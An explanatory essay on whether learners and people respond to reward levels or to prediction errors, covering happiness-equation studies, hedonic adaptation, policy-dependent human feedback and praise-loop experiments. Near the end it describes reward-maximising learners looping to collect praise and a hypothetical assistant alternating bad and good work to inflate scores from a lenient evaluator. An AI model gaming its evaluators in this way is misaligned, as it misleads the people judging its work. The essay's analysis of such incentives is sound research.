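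To pursue improvement, the ordinary assistant would have to forecast its future prediction errors and rank its actions by that forecast. Its update rule does neither, so it keeps choosing the method that earns a reward of 8 after its prediction errors have reached 0.

Engineers who want an agent to seek prediction errors have to build this in. Gershman describes a system by Simmons-Edler and colleagues with two learners. Both learn from prediction errors, but only the first seeks them, because it treats the size of the prediction error as its reward. It controls the agent's actions during training, so the agent explores situations it doesn't yet understand. The second learns from the ordinary reward and takes over when training ends.

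The best reply is that a reward function can include a comparison without anyone wanting it to. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the reward function as something that can be selected. An agent learns from one reward function throughout its life. We then score that life by an absolute measure, such as the number of offspring or the total amount of food, and keep the reward function whose agents score highest. Singh and colleagues found that, even in simple problems, many other reward functions can produce agents that score higher than agents rewarded by the absolute measure itself. Dubey and colleagues used the same procedure to search for reward functions whose agents would collect the most food, and the search often selected relative ones.

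For example, suppose the assistant has ten rounds, starts by expecting 0 from both methods and always picks the one with the higher value. It happens to try quick work first and earns 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of quick work rises to 3, so the assistant never tries careful work and earns 60 points in all. Now suppose its reward is the score minus an aspiration of 7. The first try gives a reward of −1, the value of quick work falls to −0.5, and the assistant switches to careful work. Careful work scores 8, which gives a reward of +1, so the assistant stays with it and earns 6 + 9 × 8 = 78 points. Selection for total approval would favour the assistant with the aspiration, even though approval is absolute.

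This shows that an absolute standard can produce agents with relative rewards, provided something selects among reward functions. Evolution could select among those of animals, and a designer can do so deliberately. Training a single assistant on a fixed reward involves no such selection, because only the policy changes.

Selection favours the aspiration here only because the assistant explores badly. If it tried each method once before settling on one, it would also earn 78 points with approval as its only reward. In Dubey and colleagues' test with ten fixed options, the exploration algorithm did better than every agent with an aspiration. It did worse than those agents after the rewards suddenly changed, but it wasn't designed for changing environments.

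## Whether people's feelings and choices follow the level of reward or the surprise

If natural selection favours relative rewards, we should expect to find them in people, and most of us have been disappointed by a good result because we expected a better one. But someone who enjoys a surprising reward of 6 more than an expected reward of 8 might still choose the 8 every time. Psychologists and economists have measured both feelings and choices, and the two don't always match.

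### Rating happiness between gambles

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues asked 26 people in a brain scanner to make 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants rated their happiness at that moment on a slider from 0 to 100. They started with £20 and ended with £28.51 on average. Their average happiness was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

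The equation that best predicted their ratings was

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ λ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ λ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ λ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. If they gambled, EV is the gamble's expected value, or average payoff, and RPE is the prediction error, the outcome minus EV. Terms that don't apply to a trial are 0. The baseline w₀ is a constant for each person, and the other weights measure how strongly each kind of event affects happiness. The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and makes recent trials count more. It averaged 0.61, so £1 received five trials earlier had about 8 per cent of the effect of £1 received on the current trial.

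All three weights were positive on average, and w₂ was smaller than w₃. The equation explained about 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings.

We can see how relative this kind of happiness is by combining the two terms for gambles. If a gamble pays x, its immediate effect is

w₂EV + w₃(x − EV) = w₃x − (w₃ − w₂)EV

If w₂ were 0, only the prediction error would matter. If w₂ equaled w₃, the expectation would cancel out and only the amount won would matter. The actual w₂ was between 0 and w₃, so happiness depended on both the amount and the expectation. The table uses made-up weights of 3 and 6 points per pound for w₂ and w₃.

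| Possible outcomes | Actual outcome | EV | Prediction error | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £2 or nothing | £0 | £1 | −£1 | −3 |
| Lose £2 or nothing | £0 | −£1 | +£1 | +3 |
| Win £2 or nothing | £2 | £1 | +£1 | +9 |
| Win £2 or lose £2 | £2 | £0 | +£2 | +12 |

Getting nothing feels bad if you could have won £2 and good if you could have lost £2. But winning £2 when you half expected it still feels much better than avoiding a loss.

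The equation also predicts how lowering expectations affects happiness. With these weights, expecting £1 less lowers happiness by 3 points before the outcome and raises it by 6 points afterwards. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that warns passengers of a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay and then announces a one-hour delay. Their model predicts that the average passenger would end up happier overall, although they note that the warning might have other drawbacks for the airline.

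The researchers checked the result in several ways. In one version, 22 people could always see their total earnings, so they had no need to guess how well they were doing. In another, 21 people saw the outcomes of only half their gambles. Choosing a gamble with a positive expected value made them happier even when they never learned the outcome. When they did see the outcome, their happiness rose with the size of the reward and fell with the gamble's expected value. A phone game with 18,420 unpaid players gave similar results. These players earned more points as they went on, but they didn't become happier.

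*Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021) is a replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, who preregistered their analysis plan. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists it as successful and says it mostly confirmed the original results.

Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, rather than how well they are going. Happiness stayed flat while earnings rose, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion, because earnings add up over the whole task while the equation gives almost no weight to anything more than ten trials old. If someone took a sure £1 on every trial, their predicted happiness would level off at about w₀ + 2.6w₁ even as their earnings kept rising. The steady £1 would still keep their predicted happiness above baseline. Better evidence for a comparison is that a higher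 expected value lowered happiness once people saw the outcome.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how people learn to choose. The screen showed the possible amounts, and the two outcomes of a gamble were always equally likely, so people could decide without learning from earlier prediction errors.

### Betting by the prize and feeling by the win

In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) designed a task that required learning. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed each car's prize, which varied at random, but people had to learn from experience which car won more often. In the stable version, the better car won 80 per cent of the time. In the volatile version, the better car changed every 20 races.

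People took into account both the size of the prize and the chance of winning when choosing a car. They picked the car with the higher expected value 82 per cent of the time in the stable version and 73 per cent in the volatile one. When the less likely car was the better bet because of its larger prize, people chose it 61 per cent of the time in the stable version and 76 per cent in the volatile one.

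Their happiness instead followed the probability prediction error, which is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the person's estimated chance of winning. Suppose you bet on a car that you think has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If it wins, the probability prediction error is 0.2, whether the prize is 10 points or 50. The reward prediction error would be 10 − 8 = 2 for the smaller prize and 50 − 40 = 10 for the larger one. In both versions, the probability error predicted happiness considerably better than the reward error. So people bet on larger prizes, but the size of the prize made little difference to how they felt.

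Blain and Rutledge suggest that happiness follows whatever people need to learn. People in their task had to learn the chance of winning, but the screen showed them the size of the prizes. If people had needed to learn the size too, Blain and Rutledge would expect happiness to follow it as well. It's also possible that people simply wanted their car to win, which would resemble Molinaro and Collins's goal-based account, in which people reward themselves for picking the best available option.

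The evidence that expectations mattered is weaker. The best model of happiness included both the estimated chance P and the probability error. We can combine their weights as before, leaving out the constant:

Stable version: 1.32 × win − 0.58 × P

Volatile version: 1.14 × win − 0.20 × P

Here "win" is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the volatile version, the expectation had only about a third as much effect as in the stable version. A simpler model that used only recent wins and losses did slightly worse than the best model in the stable version and about as well in the volatile one. Perhaps people had no firm expectations just after the better car changed. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that happiness didn't depend on the size of the prize than that it depended on surprise.

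Happiness and learning also seemed to depend on different memories. People's average learning rate was 0.16 in the stable version and 0.47 in the volatile one, which makes sense because old results are less useful when the odds keep changing. But the forgetting factor for happiness, which reflects how far back past results still affect mood, hardly changed, from 0.59 to 0.63, and had little to do with how fast people were learning.

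In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, people won or lost a draw on a wheel of fortune and then learned which shapes were most likely to pay off. The draw changed their mood until the end of the learning task but did not significantly affect how often they chose the better shapes. Differences in their preferences appeared one and two days later, so mood may still influence stored values after a delay.

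Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues propose a reason for such an influence in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*. If rain makes fruit more plentiful on every tree, an animal that updates its expectations one tree at a time will be too pessimistic about the trees it hasn't visited yet. A good mood after several pleasant surprises could make it raise its expectations for every tree. The animal would then learn the actual amounts faster if the improvement is real, but would overestimate the other trees for a while if it had only been lucky.

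### Unexpected exam grades

Laboratory prizes are small, so Villano and colleagues studied exam grades, which matter more to people. In the University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020), they asked 249 psychology students what grade they expected in an exam. After seeing their results, the students rated their feelings about every 45 minutes for eight hours.

The difference between the actual and expected grade predicted both positive and negative feelings. Once the analysis accounted for this difference, the grade itself had no detectable effect on positive feelings and only a modest effect on negative ones. The effect of the difference on positive feelings took more than six hours to fall by half, and its effect on negative feelings took more than eight.

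Villano and Heller (2024), in *Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors*, repeated the procedure with 687 chemistry students, for whom a low grade could rule out a medical career. The table shows the predicted change in positive feelings, in standard deviations from each student's usual level.

| Grade compared with expectation | Just after seeing it | 7.5 hours later |
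|---|---|---|
| 15 points higher | +0.71 | +0.14 |
| 15 points lower | −1.94 | −0.65 |

A bad surprise had a much larger effect than an equally large good one. Students with more symptoms of depression got less pleasure from good surprises but did not detectably differ in their response to the grade itself. A student thesis from Tartu, *The role of appraisals on emotions in academic performance context* (2026), found effects in the same directions when 50 students saw hypothetical grades, although imagining a grade is different from getting one.

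An unexpected grade changes what a student can expect in the future. For a student who expected 60 and got 75, medical school now looks more likely, whereas a student who expected 75 had already taken that into account. Someone who cared only about their career would therefore feel better after a surprising 75 than after an expected one, so these results don't show that students care more about beating their expectations than about their grades. To tell whether they do, we would need to know whether students would give up a higher grade for a lower one that exceeded their expectations, which these studies didn't test.

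Surprises can also distort what people expect. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) discusses a later study by Villano's group in which students changed their grade expectations more after good surprises than after bad ones. Suppose our assistant gets 6 or 8 points equally often, and corrects half of a positive error but only a quarter of a negative one. Its expectation will settle around 7.33, although the average score is 7. Its average error will then be about −0.33, so it will continue to be slightly disappointed on average. It will also tend to choose this work over work that always earns 7.2, even though the second kind earns more on average. This distortion comes from treating good and bad errors differently, not from rescaling the reward as range adaptation does.

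### Preferring things to get better

The best evidence that people choose improvement over level comes from choices between sequences. In a 1993 study, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people to imagine free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Most preferred the French restaurant, and 80 per cent of those who did wanted to go there in one month rather than two. But when they had to plan both dinners, one in each month, 57 per cent put the French dinner second, even though this meant waiting longer for it.

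Loewenstein and Sicherman found in 1991 that people also tend to prefer rising wages to falling ones. Gershman cites other studies in which people preferred rising payments even when the total was lower, and preferred decreasing discomfort to increasing discomfort. Hsee and Abelson reported in 1991 that satisfaction depends on both the outcome and how fast it is improving.

These preferences are hard to explain if people care only about the total and would rather have rewards sooner. Suppose you could receive 8, 6, 4 and 2 points over four rounds, or the same amounts in reverse order. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the falling sequence is worth 18.1 points and the rising one 16.3. If the rewards were money, you could also take the falling sequence and save some of the early payments to spend later.

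Gershman explains why people prefer rising sequences with his theory that they pursue expected prediction errors. He argues that, until people reach a goal, these errors roughly track how fast the goal's estimated value is rising. We can test the idea with an assistant that first expects 5 points and then adjusts its expectation by half of each error.

| Sequence | Prediction errors | Sum of errors |
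|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | −3, +0.5, +2.25, +3.125 | +2.875 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | +3, −0.5, −2.25, −3.125 | −2.875 |

An assistant that chose whichever sequence gave positive errors would choose the rising one. But these errors arise only because the assistant bases its expectations on past payments. People in these experiments usually knew the whole sequence before they chose. A temporal-difference learner that knew the sequence would expect every payment, so it would have no errors during either one. Gershman's formula, true value minus estimated value, would then give 0 for both. If the learner had the same incorrect estimate for both, the formula would give a higher result for the falling sequence, which has the higher discounted value.

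His explanation therefore works only if people keep comparing each payment with the previous ones even when they know what is coming. This is plausible, since people may get used to a wage and dislike losing part of it even if their contract said from the start that it would fall. But this kind of comparison is different from a prediction error.

Loewenstein and Prelec thought this preference probably had several causes. One is that people enjoy looking forward to things. If you save the best dinner for last, you can look forward to it for longer, and you don't spend the second month looking forward to something worse. Rutledge and colleagues' finding that a promising gamble raises happiness even if people never see the outcome fits this explanation. If anticipation is itself a reward, people could prefer the rising sequence because it gives them more reward in total. But anticipation can't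 be the only cause, since most people didn't want to delay the French dinner when it was the only one.

Memory may be another cause, because people tend to judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Rutledge and colleagues note that patients remember a painful medical procedure as less unpleasant if the doctor prolongs it with a less painful period at the end. Someone who wants good memories therefore has a reason to arrange a good ending.

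A rising wage may also appeal to people because they find it hard to save, or because it suggests that their employer values their growing skill. Loewenstein and Sicherman found a weaker preference for rising payments when the money was rental income instead of wages, which suggests that part of the preference is specific to wages. People may also expect the trend or the final level to continue after the last payment, in which case ending on 8 is better than ending on 2 even for someone who cares only about the total.

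These choices show that many people care about the order of rewards, not just the total. This doesn't necessarily mean they are pursuing prediction errors.

### Lottery winners and hedonic adaptation

In the best-known study of hedonic adaptation, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) compared 22 major lottery winners with a comparison group of 22 people who had not won and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the paralysed people at 2.96. The winners reported less pleasure from everyday activities, such as talking with a friend, than the comparison group did.

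This study can't show that we get used to almost anything, although people often cite it as evidence that we do. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't observe anyone adapting. The paralysed people were also clearly less happy than the comparison group. And with 22 people in each group, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between winners and non-winners only if the true difference was nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more.

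Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed a much larger sample, more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts, so luck determined who became richer. An extra $100,000 raised life satisfaction by about 0.037 standard deviations, and they found no evidence that the effect faded over the years. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. If the effect on life satisfaction is proportional to the prize, $1 million would raise it by about 0.37 standard deviations, a difference that Brickman and colleagues would probably have missed with their smaller sample.

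How much people adapt may also depend on what has changed. Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2010) followed 7,812 people in Germany from 1984 to 2000. People's satisfaction rose when their income or job status rose. The effect of income faded over the next four years, but the effect of status showed no clear sign of fading. A rise of one standard deviation in status had about the same effect as a rise in income of 0.52 standard deviations in the first year, and of 2.85 standard deviations when averaged over five years.

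This result is less secure than the Swedish one because people's incomes didn't change at random. A promotion may bring longer hours along with more money, and the strain of those hours may grow over time. People on the political left also adapted to income but not to status, while people on the right did the reverse, so we shouldn't conclude that people in general never get used to status.

### Adaptation over years and errors from trial to trial

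A prediction error fades when a reward stays the same, and the pleasure of a pay rise may fade too. Gershman treats these as the same process when he cites the lottery winners in support of his theory, but the prediction-error rule doesn't explain why people would adapt to income and not to status. If status is a reward, the rule subtracts expected status from actual status just as it subtracts expected income from actual income, and both errors should shrink to 0.

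The rule can also fit almost any speed of adaptation. If someone corrects half of each error every month, less than 1 per cent of the surprise from a pay rise is left after seven months. If they correct 5 per cent, about half is left after 13 or 14 months. Unless we measure the learning rate separately, we can't tell from slow adaptation whether prediction errors caused it. Someone who understands their new contract can also raise their expectations on the day they sign it. They should then have almost no further prediction errors, even if they enjoy the extra money for years.

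People may learn at more than one speed. *Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations* found that a combination of a fast and a slow learning process best explained people's choices over several days. By the end of the day, people had forgotten what they learned through the fast process, but what they learned through the slow one grew stronger by about 5 per cent a day. A slow process like this might contribute to adaptation over years, but an experiment lasting days can't confirm that.

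The wording of survey questions also matters, because researchers commonly distinguish how happy people are right now from how happy they are with their lives in general, as *Between Pleasure and Contentment* explains. In the happiness equation, a lasting change in someone's usual mood would have to come either from a steady flow of rewards or from a change in the baseline w₀, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats as a person's happiness set point. The equation doesn't explain why this set point might rise or fall over the years.

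Life satisfaction could last even if momentary happiness were only prediction error. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that life satisfaction might depend on momentary happiness added up over a longer period. The assistant's errors, for example, added up to 16 as its expectation rose from 0 to 8, and the total stayed there. If lottery winners judge their lives by a total that includes the joy of winning, they could remain more satisfied long after the joy has gone. Or they might judge their lives directly by how much they have. The Swedish data can't distinguish these explanations.

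Other processes could make happiness ratings return to their old level without any change in expectations. Winners may spend the money or move to a neighbourhood where everyone is rich. People who become paralysed may learn new skills that improve their lives. Some people may come to use the rating scale differently, so that a 4 means more than before. There is also little direct evidence linking how people learn to their general wellbeing. In a sample of more than 1,500 social media users, *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* found no significant relationship between wellbeing and how much people relied on habit rather than reward learning.

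### When happiness and points favour different choices

Comparison seems to be part of how people feel about outcomes, but the happiness equation also gives weight to the level of recent rewards. The evidence about the values people store is mixed. The bets on cars show that people can use the size of a prize even when it barely affects their happiness, but the prizes were on the screen, so people didn't have to store them. When people have to learn rewards from experience, their later choices often depend on the context in which they learned those rewards.

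It is harder to tell whether people pursue surprise. Gershman interprets the happiness data as support for the idea that people value prediction errors for their own sake. Blain and Rutledge's results allow a rough test of whether people also choose on that basis, because the bet that gave more points sometimes wasn't the one expected to make people happier.

Suppose one car has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other has a 20 per cent chance but a prize five times as large, so it is worth more points on average. In the stable version, the model gives an expected effect on happiness of (1.32 − 0.58) × 0.8 = 0.59 for the likely car and (1.32 − 0.58) × 0.2 = 0.15 for the unlikely one. The size of the prize doesn't enter the calculation, so someone trying to be as happy as possible during the task should always have backed the likely car. Yet when the unlikely car was worth more points,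 people usually chose it. Blain and Rutledge had told them to collect as many points as they could, so this doesn't show what people would do without instructions.

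## Whether human approval is ever an absolute signal

In the gambling and racing experiments, a computer awarded the money and points, so £1 or ten points were worth the same at the end of a session as at the start. Approval comes from people, who may change their standards as they watch someone work. If they do, the score is already relative when it reaches the learner, even if the learner doesn't compare it with anything.

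### The same step, praised or punished

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback depends on how the learner usually behaves. Many earlier methods for training machines with human feedback assumed it doesn't. The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long way round them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

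After every step, people moved a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats. Each dog actually followed a script. It behaved as described in the first two rounds, and in the third every dog took the alright route. The table shows how people scored the first step of that third round.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average score | Median score |
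|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punish it otherwise. If they had scored it on a fixed scale, its average score would have been about the same in all three groups. The difference between the alright and good groups was small enough to be due to chance.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour in the same situation:

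A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect after taking action a in situation s. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the learner might take in that situation, weighted by how often it takes each one.

Suppose an evaluator thinks rushed work is worth 4, quick work 6 and careful work 8. If the assistant nearly always rushes, V is about 4, so a piece of quick work has an advantage of +2. Once the assistant nearly always works carefully, V is about 8 and the same quick work has an advantage of −2. As careful work becomes a habit, its advantage shrinks from +4 to 0. This can help trainers, who can praise a halfway step until the learner can do better and don't have to keep praising a fully trained learner forever.

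The dog experiment fits this account only in part. People's feedback depended on the dog's past behavior, but it didn't simply match the advantage. When a dog had always taken the alright route, taking it again had an advantage of 0, yet people gave that step an average of −18.3. They may have been comparing it with the route they wanted as well as the route they had come to expect.

### Learning from feedback that is already relative

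A learner can use this kind of feedback if it doesn't treat the feedback as an ordinary reward. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) that updates the policy using the rule Williams analysed, with the trainer's feedback in place of the reward. His argument about baselines applies because the trainer's baseline, V(s), doesn't depend on the action the learner just chose. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH improves the policy, as judged by the trainer's underlying standard, until no small change would improve it further. In practice, the trainer has to estimate V by watching what the learner does.

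An older algorithm, TAMER, treats each score as a sample of how good the action is and picks the action with the highest estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues built a case where this fails. They trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession, and then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

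The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying and acted as a punishment. For example, if the robot had stored 8 for staying and 5 for moving, and corrected half of each error, a reward of 1 would lower the value of staying to 4.5, below the value of moving. COACH avoids this problem because any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined several skills. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, so we can't tell from this how well COACH would work with an ordinary user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to agents that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

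### Collecting praise in a loop

When parents give a child candy for using the toilet for the first time, they probably hope the child will conclude that using the toilet is right. They don't want the child to see the toilet as a source of candy. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked which of these lessons people design their praise to teach.

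The experiment used a virtual garden of nine tiles. A dog starts in the bottom left corner and should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, which takes four steps. The other four tiles are flowerbeds. Suppose the owner gives 1 point for each step towards the house and nothing for a step back. A dog that walks straight home earns 4 points. If it has ten steps, it can go back and forth three times first and earn 7. With no time limit and a discount factor of 0.99, a dog that goes back and forth forever can earn about 50, compared with just under 4 for going straight home. The simulated cyclist rode in circles for the same reason.

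In the first experiment, 39 people scored single steps, each taken by a different dog. Thirty-six of them gave scores that would have earned a dog a net reward for walking in a loop, even by their own judgement of which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would like. One six-step loop through the path and the flowerbeds earned an average of +1.20, on a scale where treats count as 1 and a shock as −1. Fifteen people mostly praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 tended to praise any step onto the path, including steps away from the house.

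A dog couldn't gain from a loop like this if the scores were true advantages based on fixed values. It would lose at least as much by going back as it had gained by going forward, for the same reason that the value estimates cancel when we add up prediction errors. The dog can gain from these loops because people don't punish retreat enough to offset their praise for progress, and some people praise retreat too.

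In a later experiment, 41 people trained one dog that, unknown to them, was scripted to improve for four days and then perform perfectly for seven. Their praise for the steps before the last one fell by about 0.05 a day. By the twelfth day it was still about 0.43, and the total for the six-step loop was no longer clearly above 0. The advantage of a correct step should be 0 for a dog that always gets it right. People therefore seemed to praise both improvement and correct behaviour itself, and they were still praising correct behaviour after a week of perfect performance.

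Ho and colleagues also let people train programs that really learned from their feedback. Some programs treated praise as a reward to maximise, and others treated it as evidence about what the teacher wanted. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path. They easily taught the programs that treated praise as evidence to go into the house, but the reward-maximisers often stayed on the path collecting praise. In the version where dogs sometimes acted at random, people had less success with reward-maximisers that planned ahead than with those that learned by trial and error. They also gave the planners slightly more praise along the way, although giving less would have removed the incentive to loop.

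Research on punishment also treats feedback as a message. In *Punishment*, people expected a punishment that took nothing from the offender to work as well as one that did, as long as it communicated something. Silence can also carry a message, and Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed learning algorithms that allow for this. If a trainer usually scolds mistakes and says nothing about correct steps, silence means "good", but a learner that treats feedback as a plain reward records silence as 0.

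### An evaluator who gets used to good work

Suppose an evaluator scores our assistant by the rule

score = 5 + quality − expected quality

The evaluator expects a quality of 5 at first and closes half the gap between expected and actual quality after each round. The assistant always produces work of quality 8. The last column of the table shows the quality it would need to keep its score at 8, assuming it also met that requirement in every earlier round, which makes the evaluator's expectation rise faster.

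| Round | Expected quality | Score for steady quality of 8 | Quality needed to keep scoring 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 7.25 | 5.75 | 11 |
| 4 | 7.625 | 5.375 | 12.5 |

The quality of the work stays the same, but the score falls towards 5. To keep scoring 8, the assistant has to improve by 1.5 points every round. It appears to be trying to beat its own record, although its only objective is a high score and it makes no comparison itself.

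Whether this evaluator still encourages good work depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. In any round, careful work of quality 8 scores 2 points more than quick work of quality 6, whatever the evaluator expects, so an assistant that considers only the immediate score will learn to prefer careful work. But careful work also leaves the evaluator's expectation 1 point higher than quick work would in the next round, 0.5 higher in the round after, and so on. Later scores fall by the same amounts, which add up to 2 points and cancel the gain.

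With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses count for about 1.64 points, so careful work brings a net gain of only 0.36. If careful work requires extra effort worth 0.5 points to the assistant, a far-sighted assistant should do quick work. On a fixed scale, careful work would gain the full 2 points, which would justify the effort. An evaluator who kept a separate expectation for each method would discourage careful work even more, because both methods would end up scoring 5.

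If the evaluator follows the rule exactly, the assistant gains nothing in the long run by doing bad work on purpose to make its next piece look better. Suppose it alternates between quality 8 and quality 2. Once the evaluator's expectations settle into a pattern, the scores are 9 and 1. Their average is 5, which is also what steady work of any quality earns in the end. But if the evaluator is too polite to give less than 5, the scores are 9 and 5, so alternating earns an average of 7, more than steady good work. This resembles the dog's loop, because the evaluator rewards improvement without fully penalising decline.

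An assistant that knew the rule could work out the quality behind each score by adding the expected quality and subtracting 5. It would then know that its work had been equally good all along. But its reward would still be the score, so it would still be under pressure to improve.

A better solution may be to ask evaluators to rate the learner's current ability. Ho and colleagues also asked people to do this for the dog at the end of each day, and the ratings followed its true ability very closely, with average correlations of 0.95 in one experiment and 0.93 in another. Ratings of the dog's improvement were less accurate, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. So people who reduced their praise as a dog got better could still judge how good it was. However, a high correlation shows only that the ratings rose and fell with the dog's ability, and a rating of 0.8 might mean something different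 for another dog or another person.

### Self-esteem and unexpected approval

The people who receive approval may also respond to it relative to what they expected. In *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem* (2017), Will, Rutledge and colleagues told 40 young adults that 184 strangers had read their online profiles and decided whether they liked them. A computer actually generated the verdicts. A colour marked each stranger as belonging to one of four groups, which approved 85, 70, 30 or 15 per cent of the time. Participants guessed each verdict before seeing a thumbs up or thumbs down. After every two or three verdicts, they rated how good they felt about themselves.

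The model that best explained these ratings was

Self-esteem(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ λ^(t−j) SPEⱼ

SPE, the social prediction error, is the approval received minus the approval expected. As in the happiness equation, w₀ is the person's baseline and λ is a forgetting factor, which averaged about 0.65. If we count approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, a thumbs up produces an error of 0.15 from the friendliest group and 0.85 from the harshest, for someone who knows the odds. Approval from the harshest group did raise self-esteem the most, and disapproval from the friendliest group lowered it the most.

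According to this model, someone who always gets approval and fully expects it has only baseline self-esteem. In the happiness equation, expected rewards also had a positive effect of their own. Will and colleagues tried adding a separate term for expectations to the self-esteem model, but it didn't improve the model enough to justify the extra complexity.

The measured effect of expectations was small, though. Changes in self-esteem correlated at 0.18 with the verdicts and, after the researchers removed the effect of the verdicts, at −0.06 with expectations. We can't treat these correlations as the weights of approval and expectation, partly because expectations vary over a narrower range than the verdicts, which are all or nothing. The level of approval may also matter in a way the experiment couldn't detect, because a person's baseline could reflect years of approval from family and friends,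 but the model treats it as a constant.

Low, Hopper and colleagues (2022), in *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval*, reanalysed data from this task for one sample of 60 people, including 39 from the earlier study, and another of 61 people with very high or very low self-esteem. In their model, people hold beliefs about how likely others are to approve of them, and new evidence changes an uncertain belief more than a firm one. Self-esteem then depends on how fast people think their approval is rising or falling, so Low and colleagues compare self-esteem to a speedometer.

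This model fitted both samples better than the earlier one, although it did much better for only about a tenth of the participants. The evidence that self-esteem follows the rate of change is indirect, because the groups' approval rates were set in advance and the model estimates the change from recent surprises. To separate change from surprise, we would need approval that rises predictably, and so without prediction errors.

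### Growing esteem and constant esteem

Aronson and Linder (1965) tried a version of this with real conversations. Each of eighty female students met another student seven times and, after each meeting, overheard that student describe her to the experimenter. The other student worked for the experimenter and followed a script. At the end, the participants rated how much they liked her from −10 to +10.

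| What they overheard | Average liking |
|---|---|
| Negative at first, then positive | 7.67 |
| Positive throughout | 6.42 |
| Negative throughout | 2.52 |
| Positive at first, then negative | 0.87 |

Participants liked her best when she gradually came to like them, even though she said fewer nice things in total. We would expect this if people get used to praise. But praise from someone who started out critical is also more likely to be sincere, so participants may have responded to that sincerity rather than to the improvement itself.

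The result has not replicated consistently. Tognoli and Keisner failed to reproduce it in 1972. Berscheid, Brothen and Graziano reported in 1976 that people who heard only one evaluator liked her more if her opinion had improved, but that people who heard two evaluators preferred the one who had praised them throughout. If that finding holds, improving approval may feel better on its own, but people may still choose constant praise when both are available.

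### Posting for likes

Likes on social media provide evidence about what people do to get approval. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) studied more than a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and the rest on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

The researchers looked at the time between posts. Their model treats posting as a trade-off in which posting again quickly takes more effort but waiting means missing out on likes. To see how this works, suppose the effort costs C/τ, where τ is the number of hours between posts, and waiting costs R̄τ, where R̄ is the average reward per hour. The total cost is lowest when

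τ = √(C/R̄)

If C is 16, the best interval is four hours when R̄ is 1 and two hours when R̄ is 4. The average reward is again the reward given up per unit of time, as it was for an animal deciding how fast to work.

In the model, people learn from the difference between the reward they get and a reference level that depends on their own average reward. They use this difference to update their estimate of the average, and the estimate affects how often they post. A person could therefore keep posting often even after coming to expect many likes.

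On Instagram, the gaps between posts were about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours) shorter when a person's estimated average reward was high rather than low. On the three forums, they were 8, 16 and 18 per cent shorter. For about 70 per cent of Instagram users, the learning model explained posting times better than a model without learning.

Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether likes caused the difference. They gave 176 people 25 minutes to post memes whenever they wanted. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

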